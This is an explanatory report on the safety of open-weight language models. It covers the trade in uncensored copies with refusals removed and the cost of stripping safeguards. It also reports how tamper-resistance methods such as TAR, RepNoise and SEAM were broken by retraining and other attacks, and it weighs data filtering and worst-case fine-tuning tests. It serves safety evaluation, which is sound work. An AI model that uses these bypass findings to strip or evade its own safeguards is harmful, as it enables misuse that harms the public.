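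Taking copies down has limited effect. One Hugging Face account had published 936 repackaged models before it disappeared, and 10a Labs says other copies of those models still circulate. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other platforms. Repackaging is more concentrated than refusal removal. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, so action against a few accounts could slow the supply of convenient versions.

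Many people use these copies for role-play, fiction or legitimate security work. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The other 1,232 could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. The harm is clearer for image generators. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

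### What people pay for

Companies also sell uncensored models commercially, mostly as access to models whose refusals have already been removed. Venice.ai, which hosts AI models, charges $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for its own uncensored model. It also hosts a version of Z.AI's GLM 4.7 Flash whose refusals someone removed with the free tool. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models. One of them, the role-play service Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

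Venice.ai also provides the clearest case of someone paying to have refusals removed. It commissioned the creator of the Dolphin models to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, which Venice.ai says refuses 2.2% of requests. Other users then made 73 repackaged copies and gave them away. With free copies available, removing refusals is a poor basis for a business. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, but experienced members of those forums were also teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the paid criminal services.

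### What still costs money

For someone who wants harmful help from an open-weight model, the cost is roughly

cost = min(*J*, *R*, *D*) + *H*

where *J* is the cost of finding a jailbreak that works, *R* is the cost of removing the refusals, *D* is the cost of finding a modified copy, and *H* is the cost of running the model. A more jailbreak-resistant model has a higher *J*. Once somebody has posted a good modified copy, *D* is little more than the time it takes to download, and a higher *J* no longer affects the total. Hadley reports that people have stripped large open-weight models within days of release.

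The remaining term, *H*, depends mainly on the size of the model. About 41% of the modified models in 10a Labs' survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop or a gaming computer. Models of this size are much less capable than the largest open-weight models, so the number of modified copies in circulation is a poor measure of how much dangerous help is available.

The largest models are too big for home hardware. Hadley's example has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up about 1.4 terabytes even after compression to half a byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require 18 of them. At $2.50 each per hour, they would cost $45 an hour, or roughly $32,000 for a month of continuous use, not counting the extra memory the model needs while it runs. A teenager with a grudge probably won't manage this, but a criminal group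 could afford it, especially if it needed the model for only a few hours.

People who cannot afford the hardware may still be able to use a frontier model stripped of its refusals. Hadley points out that someone could host one in a permissive jurisdiction and sell accounts to anyone, much as Venice.ai does with smaller models. He argues that companies hosting models for others should check who is running stripped ones at scale. Such checks would miss the few people who own enough GPUs, about 18 H100s, to run the model themselves.

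## Training safeguards that resist modification

A developer could try to make refusals harder to remove by training the model to keep them when its weights are later changed. If this worked well enough, people who downloaded the model would have to use jailbreaks to get past its refusals. A jailbreak score would then apply to every downloaded copy, and it would matter to a release decision much as it does for a hosted model. Researchers have published many defences of this kind since 2024, but outsiders have broken the best-known ones.

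Casper and colleagues note that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough retraining on enough data, so tamper resistance aims to make removal take more work than attackers will put in. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

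Once someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards and shares the result, anyone can use it. For the safeguards to prevent misuse, removing them therefore has to cost more than the best-funded person willing to share the modified model would pay, which may be far more than a typical misuser could afford.

### Tampering Attack Resistance

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer repeatedly retrains the model on dangerous material, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The method is meant to resist attackers with limited computing power, because someone who could spend a large share of the model's original training budget could train a model without safeguards instead.

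In symbols, TAR looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*λ* · E[*T*(*A*(*θ*))] + *μ* · *U*(*θ*)

Here *A* is a simulated attack, and *A*(*θ*) is the weights it produces. *T* is low when the attacked model still does badly on dangerous text, and E is the average over attacks drawn at random from a prepared set. *U* is low when the model, before any attack, still does well on harmless text. It adds the model's ordinary prediction error to a measure of how far its internal activity has drifted since this stage of training began. *λ* and *μ* set how much each aim counts. For dangerous biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set *λ* to 4 and *μ* to 1.

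They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and trained it to respond to dangerous text with close to random internal activity. An attacker could still remove this first safeguard easily. They then ran 750 training cycles. In each cycle, they simulated attacks of 64 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. They measured *T* on the attacked weights, worked out which change would reduce it, and made that change to the original weights. Calculating this change exactly would require tracing how each attack depended on the weights it started from, so they treated the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

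The choice of *T* mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible next words than by rewarding it for making large errors on dangerous text. By the end of training, rewarding even predictions hindered the simulated attacker at every step. When large errors were rewarded, the model learned to make huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

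They tested the result on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions leave out the dangerous details. Random guessing scores 25%, and the table gives average scores after 24 to 26 retraining attacks.

| Subject | Ordinary model | TAR model before attacks | TAR model after attacks | General knowledge: ordinary / TAR |
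|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

With four other methods, the biosecurity score climbed back to between 61% and 66% after the same attacks, so TAR looked like a large advance. But it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a developer whose competitors don't accept any.

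TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five retraining attacks, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time against a TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. The same experiment tested a model with a different defence, representation rerouting. This model had resisted jailbreaks well before retraining, but afterwards they succeeded 84.8% of the time, the worst result of the five models compared. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a good jailbreak score is not a reliable sign that a model will be hard to alter.

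### Unlearning and self-destructing models

Unlearning methods try to erase dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned, usually without rehearsing an attack. Representation Noising (RepNoise), for example, trains the model to predict ordinary text well and harmful answers badly, while making its internal activity on harmful text look like random noise. If this erased the knowledge, an attacker would have to teach it to the model again. TAR starts with a similar safeguard, then adds the rehearsals. According to Qi and colleagues, the RepNoise paper reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

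With a self-destructing model, an attacker can retrain the model but ruins it by doing so. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built one with a method called SEAM. It relies on gradients, which show how training on given examples would change each weight. Let *h* be the gradient for harmful examples and *b* the gradient for harmless ones. SEAM minimises

*F*(*θ*) + *α* · *P*(*θ*) + *β* · cos(*h*, *b*)

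The cosine, cos(*h*, *b*), is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Pushing it towards −1 makes each step towards harmful skill also a step away from general competence. *F* is low when the model predicts harmful answers badly, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more along the way. *P* is low when the model reliably refuses harmful requests. The numbers *α* and *β*, which Wang and colleagues set to 1 and 0.01, weight the last two terms. Calculating exactly how the cosine changes with the model's weights would take too much computing power for a large model, so they estimated it by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

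SEAM, tested mainly on Llama-2-7B, barely changed the model's average score on general tests (50.8%, against 51.6% before). After gentle retraining on 1,000 harmful examples, the model stayed mostly harmless. The most aggressive retraining pushed its general score below 30%, close to what guessing would score on some of the tests.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness score passes 10% while its general score stays above 30%. None of their main attacks met both conditions. In a separate test, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with seven others. The gentlest attack reached 11.7% harmfulness with a general score of 49.7%, which narrowly counts as a success by their standard, though the undefended model reached 27.1% harmfulness.

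Self-destruction is a limited deterrent, because an attacker who ruins a copy loses only the time and computing spent on it. Wang and colleagues reported that SEAM withstood several attacks designed with it in mind. They leave open whether it would survive attacks built to gain a particular harmful skill while preserving general ability, and they have not tested it on very large models.

### How the defences held up

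Qi and colleagues repeated the published tests of RepNoise and TAR, using the developers' own models and software. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. In two of the three settings they tried, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. The TAR paper had reported three attacks as failures or partial successes, but for each attack, the most successful of five runs raised the biosecurity score above 60%. An attacker can repeat an attack until it works, so a defence that holds only on some runs offers little protection.

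The earlier version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues quote claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the current version claims resistance to only hundreds of steps.

The safeguards also failed to remove the dangerous knowledge. If it had been removed, training the model on unrelated text should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples were enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. They also restored much of the TAR model's biosecurity score using only text that its developers had classed as safe for it to know. An earlier TAR model's score rose from about 25% to above 45% without retraining when the testers changed the question format. The next version fixed this but was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

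Other researchers have found unlearning similarly shallow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, say that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. In a broader review of safeguard tests, Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result to hold up in outside testing is resistance to several hundred training steps.

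Several hundred training steps cost very little on a small model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps in one study of relatively small models cost about $200, which works out to about $10 for 500 steps.

In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that they had bypassed the safeguards of TAR and SEAM models without retraining, with success rates of 16% to 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues more generally that resistance to retraining is only part of tamper resistance, because users may have easier ways around a safeguard.

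Kuo and colleagues also retrained protected versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Afterwards, the ordinary model gave harmful answers to 76.6% of requests, the SEAM version to 73.4% and the TAR version to 50.4%. TAR helped somewhat, but SEAM made almost no difference and apparently did not destroy the model. The researchers built the protected versions themselves, using different training data from the SEAM paper, so the original SEAM version might do better.

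Their versions also lost more general knowledge than the original papers suggest. On the MMLU exam, the ordinary model scored 68.0%, the SEAM version 63.0% and the TAR version 47.4%.

A 2026 benchmark combines safety and usefulness in one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, retrain each model on potentially harmful material for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and calculate the area under the curve of

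safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

Safety is the model's error rate on biosecurity questions after *t* steps, and capability is its average score on three general exams. The two are multiplied, so a safe model with very low capability still gets a low score.

The TAR model ranked last of 11, with a score of 0.145. Over the whole run it scored 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. Random guessing would score about 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for capability, so the TAR model seems to have often given no valid answer. The best of the three protected models scored 0.321, and a closely related model without special protection scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per exam, that difference is too small to be meaningful. The measure also gives a high safety score to a model that never knew much biology, whether or not it can resist an attack.

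Kuo and colleagues proposed a defence called ART, which adds their own attack to those simulated during training. Combining ART with TAR reduced that attack's success rate from 83% to 67%, and the success rate of retraining from 50.4% to 43.0%. Even then, an attacker would still get harmful answers to a large share of requests.

### What a credible result must state

A claim of tamper resistance should state the attacker's budget. Researchers measure this in steps, text processed, computing time or effort, which makes their papers hard to compare. Money is the most useful unit for a release decision, because a developer can compare it with the $200 or less that it took to remove the safeguards from an ordinary model. The budget should include the labour of running the attack and collecting harmful examples, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding the examples is much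 of an obstacle.

Developers should test a safeguard against different kinds of attack and use the result of the strongest one as the headline figure. In the early version of the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were variations on the same kind of retraining with the same data. Two others used a cheaper and very common form of retraining, which largely broke the safeguard. The paper's main result averaged all 28 attacks, so these two hardly affected it, although a sensible attacker would have picked one of them. Qi and colleagues ask developers to repeat each attack several times and report the worst outcome. A developer that cannot test the full range of attacks a claim covers should narrow the claim.

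Someone other than the developer should also run the tests, using software that many people have already checked. Qi and colleagues found an error in the original RepNoise software that probably weakened its attacks. They also found that 75.3% of the test examples appeared in the training data. Outside testers need to understand how the defence works, too. Much of TAR's apparent strength came from instability in the first few steps of retraining, and once Qi and colleagues understood this, they could consistently recover most of the biosecurity score.

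Developers should report how much the safeguard reduces the model's usefulness, including on harmless questions close to the dangerous subject. A model may lose the ability to help a biology student while its score on a broad exam hardly changes. Developers should also check for new safety problems. Qi and colleagues found that the TAR model answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

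### Whether the work is worth continuing

Qi and colleagues criticize these methods but want the research to continue. They accept that the methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and that improved versions may do better. A safeguard that can't stop a determined attacker can also be useful if it achieves the much easier goal of preventing accidental damage. For example, a company can weaken an open model's refusals by accident when adapting the model to its own documents. If the refusals survived such adaptation, the original model's jailbreak score would be a better guide to how well the company's finished product resists jailbreaks.

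These safeguards could also help hosted models. A provider that lets customers retrain a model on the provider's machines can limit the number of steps and inspect the training data, so a safeguard that lasts several hundred steps might be enough. It would also give some protection if someone stole the weights.

The methods are also new, and researchers have not tried some obvious improvements. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance training for much longer or starting it during pretraining. They also suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, since each existing method covers only a narrow class. Another proposal is to teach models false information about dangerous procedures, but the false beliefs do not yet hold reliably across situations and can disturb the model's other knowledge.

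Work in a related field gives reason to doubt tamper-resistant safeguards. Researchers have spent years trying to protect AI models against inputs subtly altered to fool them. Qi and colleagues point out that defences published at leading conferences have repeatedly been broken by slightly different attacks, and still are. Tamper resistance is arguably harder, since the attacker can change the model as well as the input.

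No one seems to know how these defences behave on large models either. Each step of an attack takes more compute on a larger model, which helps the defender, but an attacker could need more steps or fewer. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of this. Most of the experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the open-weight models that governments worry about have hundreds of billions or more.

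A developer deciding on a release now should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals soon after publication, whatever tamper-resistance training it has had, unless outside testers have tried hard to break that particular model and failed. Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility that training a finished model can never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. If so, developers would have to leave the dangerous material out of the training data from the start.

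## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering, which leaves dangerous documents out of the training data, still works after someone removes a model's refusals. The model no longer refuses dangerous questions, but it lacks the information to answer them, so the attacker has to train it on the subject. That takes the missing material, enough expertise to judge it, and the computing power to train on it.

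Filtering should work best when the dangerous knowledge consists of specific facts. Thinking Machines Lab argues that much of the relevant knowledge in biology is findings about protocols, reagents and conditions, which a model learns from specific documents and can't simply infer. The company treats this as a hypothesis, since a model that reasons well might work out some of the missing facts.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

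*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied what a filter had removed from it. The last 50 billion tokens were for mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller mix with more instructional and specialist material.

Checking every document closely would have cost too much, so the filter worked in two stages. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks and were kept. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, processed the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. Filtering took a day and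 a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $7,200 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model did.

They also tried a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term search flagged: 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The milder version used the classifier only in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Both versions probably discarded a lot of harmless biology text, because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little.

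O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with the biology questions from WMDP, which Tamirisa and colleagues also used for TAR. The questions were easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so they dropped those that other models could guess from the options alone. They also built a second, harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss on general tests outside biology.

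### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by retraining them on the same 24,453 documents, twice through, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning this material throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as the safeguards added after training could.

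These tests mainly compared data filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues did not directly compare filtering with TAR because TAR was expensive and hard to run reliably.

| Attack | Filtered model | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on dangerous biology | Resists for about 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner |
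| Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text | No change | Quickly stops working |
| Prompt with 16 worked examples | Some resistance | More resistance |
| Prompt that contains the answer | Uses it | Mostly fails to use it |
| Retraining, then a prompt that contains the answer | Uses it | Uses it |

The retraining on harmless data is the most informative test, because the RepNoise and TAR models had failed it. It brought back no dangerous knowledge in the filtered models. Tampering directly with the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but did not work on the harder test, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it mostly improved the models' guessing.

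Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, or roughly $170 at $5 per GPU-hour, and an attacker could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues concede this and put more weight on the cost of the data. WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to put together a good set of training documents. Dangerous material would be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless stand-ins, but nobody knows how good the material has to be for the attack to work.

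If that estimate is about right, filtering raises the price of a dangerous biology assistant from a couple of hundred dollars to tens of thousands, and making one requires knowledge that most people don't have. That should stop nearly all amateurs from retraining the model themselves, but a well-funded group could still do it and share its copy with them.

The models were also small and weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the public WMDP biology questions, and they gave none of the models chat training. No one knows whether a filtered model a hundred times larger would stay resistant for as long. The researchers also added false biology documents to the training data to try to make the effect of filtering last longer, but this often raised the models' scores.

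### Supplied information and bad habits

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, which is the best argument for using both filtering and circuit breaking. But no combination held up when the model was retrained and then given a prompt that contained the answer.

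This gap matters because anyone who downloads a model can connect it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search engine could look the information up without the model. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a strong model that can read dozens of papers, reconcile them and explain why an experiment failed, since most of the help then comes from the model's reasoning.

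Filtering also seems to keep facts out of a model but do little about its habits. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can pick up insults and a readiness to comply from almost any text, because neither requires precise knowledge. A detailed laboratory method appears in few documents, and a developer can remove those. Filtering therefore can't replace refusals for harms such as harassment, which require no rare knowledge.

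### OpenAI's partial filter

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but had no such cut. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide what either could answer. gpt-oss did no worse than o4-mini in biology, although it should have if the cut had worked.

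This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. Halving a dataset leaves most widely repeated facts in the half that remains, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. OpenAI also reused its hazard filter from an older model, GPT-4o. If o4-mini's training data went through that filter too, the comparison tested only the effect of the halving. The two models surely also differ in other ways that could mask a small loss.

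Wallace and colleagues suggest that because halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it. For a release decision, a developer's statement that it filtered the data is of little use without a measured effect. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked.

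### Hacking skill and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is harder in cybersecurity because attackers and programmers need much the same skill. Finding a flaw in a program and fixing it both take a close understanding of what the program does. A developer can leave the literature on weaponising biological viruses out of the training data and still sell a good coding assistant, but it can't do so without material on programming.

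Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Maier (2026), summarising the post in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the general coding work.

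Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test. The model received a program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The programs included software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. To pass, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for two other models.

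| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. All four scores would fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved. If the test was that small, the drop amounts to two tasks, which could easily be luck.

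The effect may be so small because Moonshot filtered late, or because ordinary coding practice teaches a model to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, points out that the company did not repeat pretraining, so the new model inherited whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. The second reason probably matters more, because the released model improved by almost 48 points over Kimi K3 even though Moonshot had removed the security material it found in the later stages. A model pretrained from scratch without security texts might be worse at hacking, but it would still need to be good at code.

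According to a Reuters report, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argued that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier notes that Moonshot places the model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot did not argue that the released model lacks dangerous knowledge. Its comparison depends on what other models can already do, and would be equally valid or invalid if Moonshot had filtered nothing.

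The company still deserves credit for publishing the score with and without the removal, which few developers do. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the released weights went up on Hugging Face in early November, so outsiders can now check the 81%. They can't check the drop unless Moonshot shares the version it trained with the security material.

### Why a jailbreak score can't tell ignorance from refusal

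A jailbreak succeeds when the model tries to help and its answer is good enough to count. Roughly,

score = *w* × *k*

where *w* is the share of harmful requests on which the model tries to help, and *k* is the share of those attempts that contain real help. Refusal training lowers *w* and data filtering lowers *k*. Testers who report only the product can't say which of the two kept it low, as in this invented example.

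| | *w* | *k* | Jailbreak score | Score once refusals are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject, refuses | 2% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Ignorant of the subject, complies | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Both models get the same excellent score, but only the second might be safe to publish. The StrongREJECT grader's scoring method does not distinguish between them.

A grader who isn't an expert can make the opposite mistake and accept nearly everything written by the model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, which makes the safer model look far more dangerous. High scores are therefore ambiguous too. The ones FAR.AI reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro don't indicate whether Moonshot's removal of dangerous training data worked.

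A model's willingness to attempt attacks can far exceed its skill at carrying them out. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 readily attempted attacks in the government tests but failed to run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41. A test that counted only refusals would have given Kimi K3 a very low score for resistance without showing that it failed all 41 tasks.

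To measure what a model knows, testers have to keep refusals from affecting its score. This was easy for O'Brien and colleagues, because their models had no refusal training and the WMDP questions are mild enough to ask directly. A developer with a finished chat model has to remove its refusals first, then compare it with a version trained on unfiltered data. If the two get similar scores, the filtering is not a reason to release the model's weights.

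## Testing the model an attacker could build

In worst-case testing, testers remove a model's refusals and train it for harmful tasks to measure how harmful they can make it. Jailbreak tests instead examine the model as the developer will publish it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open-weight models by what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights through further training. A developer can judge a hosted model as it will run, with its refusals and monitoring in place.

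Developers long relied on refusal rates instead. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, criticise the developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviews what the main developers had disclosed by July 2025. Meta said it had tested whether its Llama models could help with weapons of mass destruction but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 had a brief section on refusals, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

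### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. The released model did well on the company's own jailbreak test, which added known jailbreaks to four groups of harmful requests. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model gave unsafe answers to between 0.7% and 2.1% of these requests.

Wallace and colleagues then trained a nearly finished version of the model to comply with unsafe requests. Although the model had an excellent jailbreak score, this further training cut its refusal rate on such requests to almost 0%. It kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

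The study assumed a much more capable attacker than the hobbyists who strip refusals for a few dollars. This attacker knows machine learning well and can run large-scale reinforcement learning, collect specialist data and spend at least $1 million on GPU time, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That last limit is more about skill than money, since OpenAI's training run took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $5 million at $2.50 an hour, which is also a seven-figure sum.

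To represent this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version of the model for biology and another for cyberattacks. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, some of which a novice probably could not have put together. Four of the tests had human expert scores for comparison.

| Test | What the model has to do | Retrained gpt-oss and human experts | Retrained gpt-oss and open-weight rivals |
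|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Answer questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the experts' 20% | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that usually require experience in the field | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | Below the experts' 54% | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
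| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) | Clearly ahead |

The long-form questions show that testing the released model can be badly misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero on them because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the experts. Models seldom refuse the other three tests because the questions are fairly harmless. On those tests, the retrained model still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory work.

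Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse requests. gpt-oss scored one point higher on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

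The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability even after this training. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

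### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. The original model had never refused these tasks, so refusals made no difference, and a jailbreak score would have been irrelevant to this part of the release decision.

The training also made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed 3 points behind o3. None of the models could complete any of five simulated attacks on small computer networks without help. Most failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on approaches that were working.

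Attackers can also keep trying. To estimate what that would achieve, Wallace and colleagues adapted the usual formula for repeated tries:

share of challenges solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*K*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one try and *K* is the number of tries. A model often fails the same way twice, so each extra try adds less than it would if the tries were independent, and the exponent *α* accounts for this. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines could run that many, but 367 attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

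These results quickly became outdated. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's exploitation tasks. That was a different test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but current open-weight models may be better at hacking than gpt-oss was.

### How far the gpt-oss results can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks to get past the open-weight rivals' refusals, but they did not retrain the rivals for biology, as they did gpt-oss, or give them the same tools, except for a browser in some comparisons. They acknowledge that this understates the worst the rivals could do. The unequal treatment makes gpt-oss look more advanced relative to its rivals than it was, so it strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little to what open-weight models could already do. The judgement of whether gpt-oss was dangerous in itself depends instead on the comparisons with o3 and human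 experts, and on OpenAI having been right about o3.

Other limits of the testing could make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training dataset was fairly small and lacked, for example, real-world software flaws unknown to defenders. The software that let the model use tools was basic. An attacker might also gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, so they may not reflect how much the model would help with a real one.

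Most of the gain in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, which are both fairly cheap. An attacker with far less than $1 million could probably have obtained much of the same ability, so the biology results are still relevant to ordinary misuse despite the large assumed budget.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It rejected a recommendation to use better agent software in every test, because it had tried some elsewhere and expected little benefit. METR (2025) describes its review as intentionally narrow in scope. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. Most open-weight models had received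 less outside checking than this, but the reviewers did not independently repeat the study.

### Measuring the safety gap

Few developers can match OpenAI's training resources, but a simpler worst-case test only requires removing the model's refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI built free software to do this. It measures the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

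Ideally, testers would ask for dangerous help and have experts mark the answers, but publishing such questions with correct answers would be a hazard. The toolkit instead estimates

dangerous capability = *c* × *a*

where *c* is the share of dangerous requests the model complies with, and *a* is its accuracy on WMDP's harmless questions about related subjects. The gap is this product after refusal removal minus the product before. For example, a model with 85% accuracy that goes from complying with 4% of requests to complying with 95% rises from 0.03 to 0.81, a gap of 0.78.

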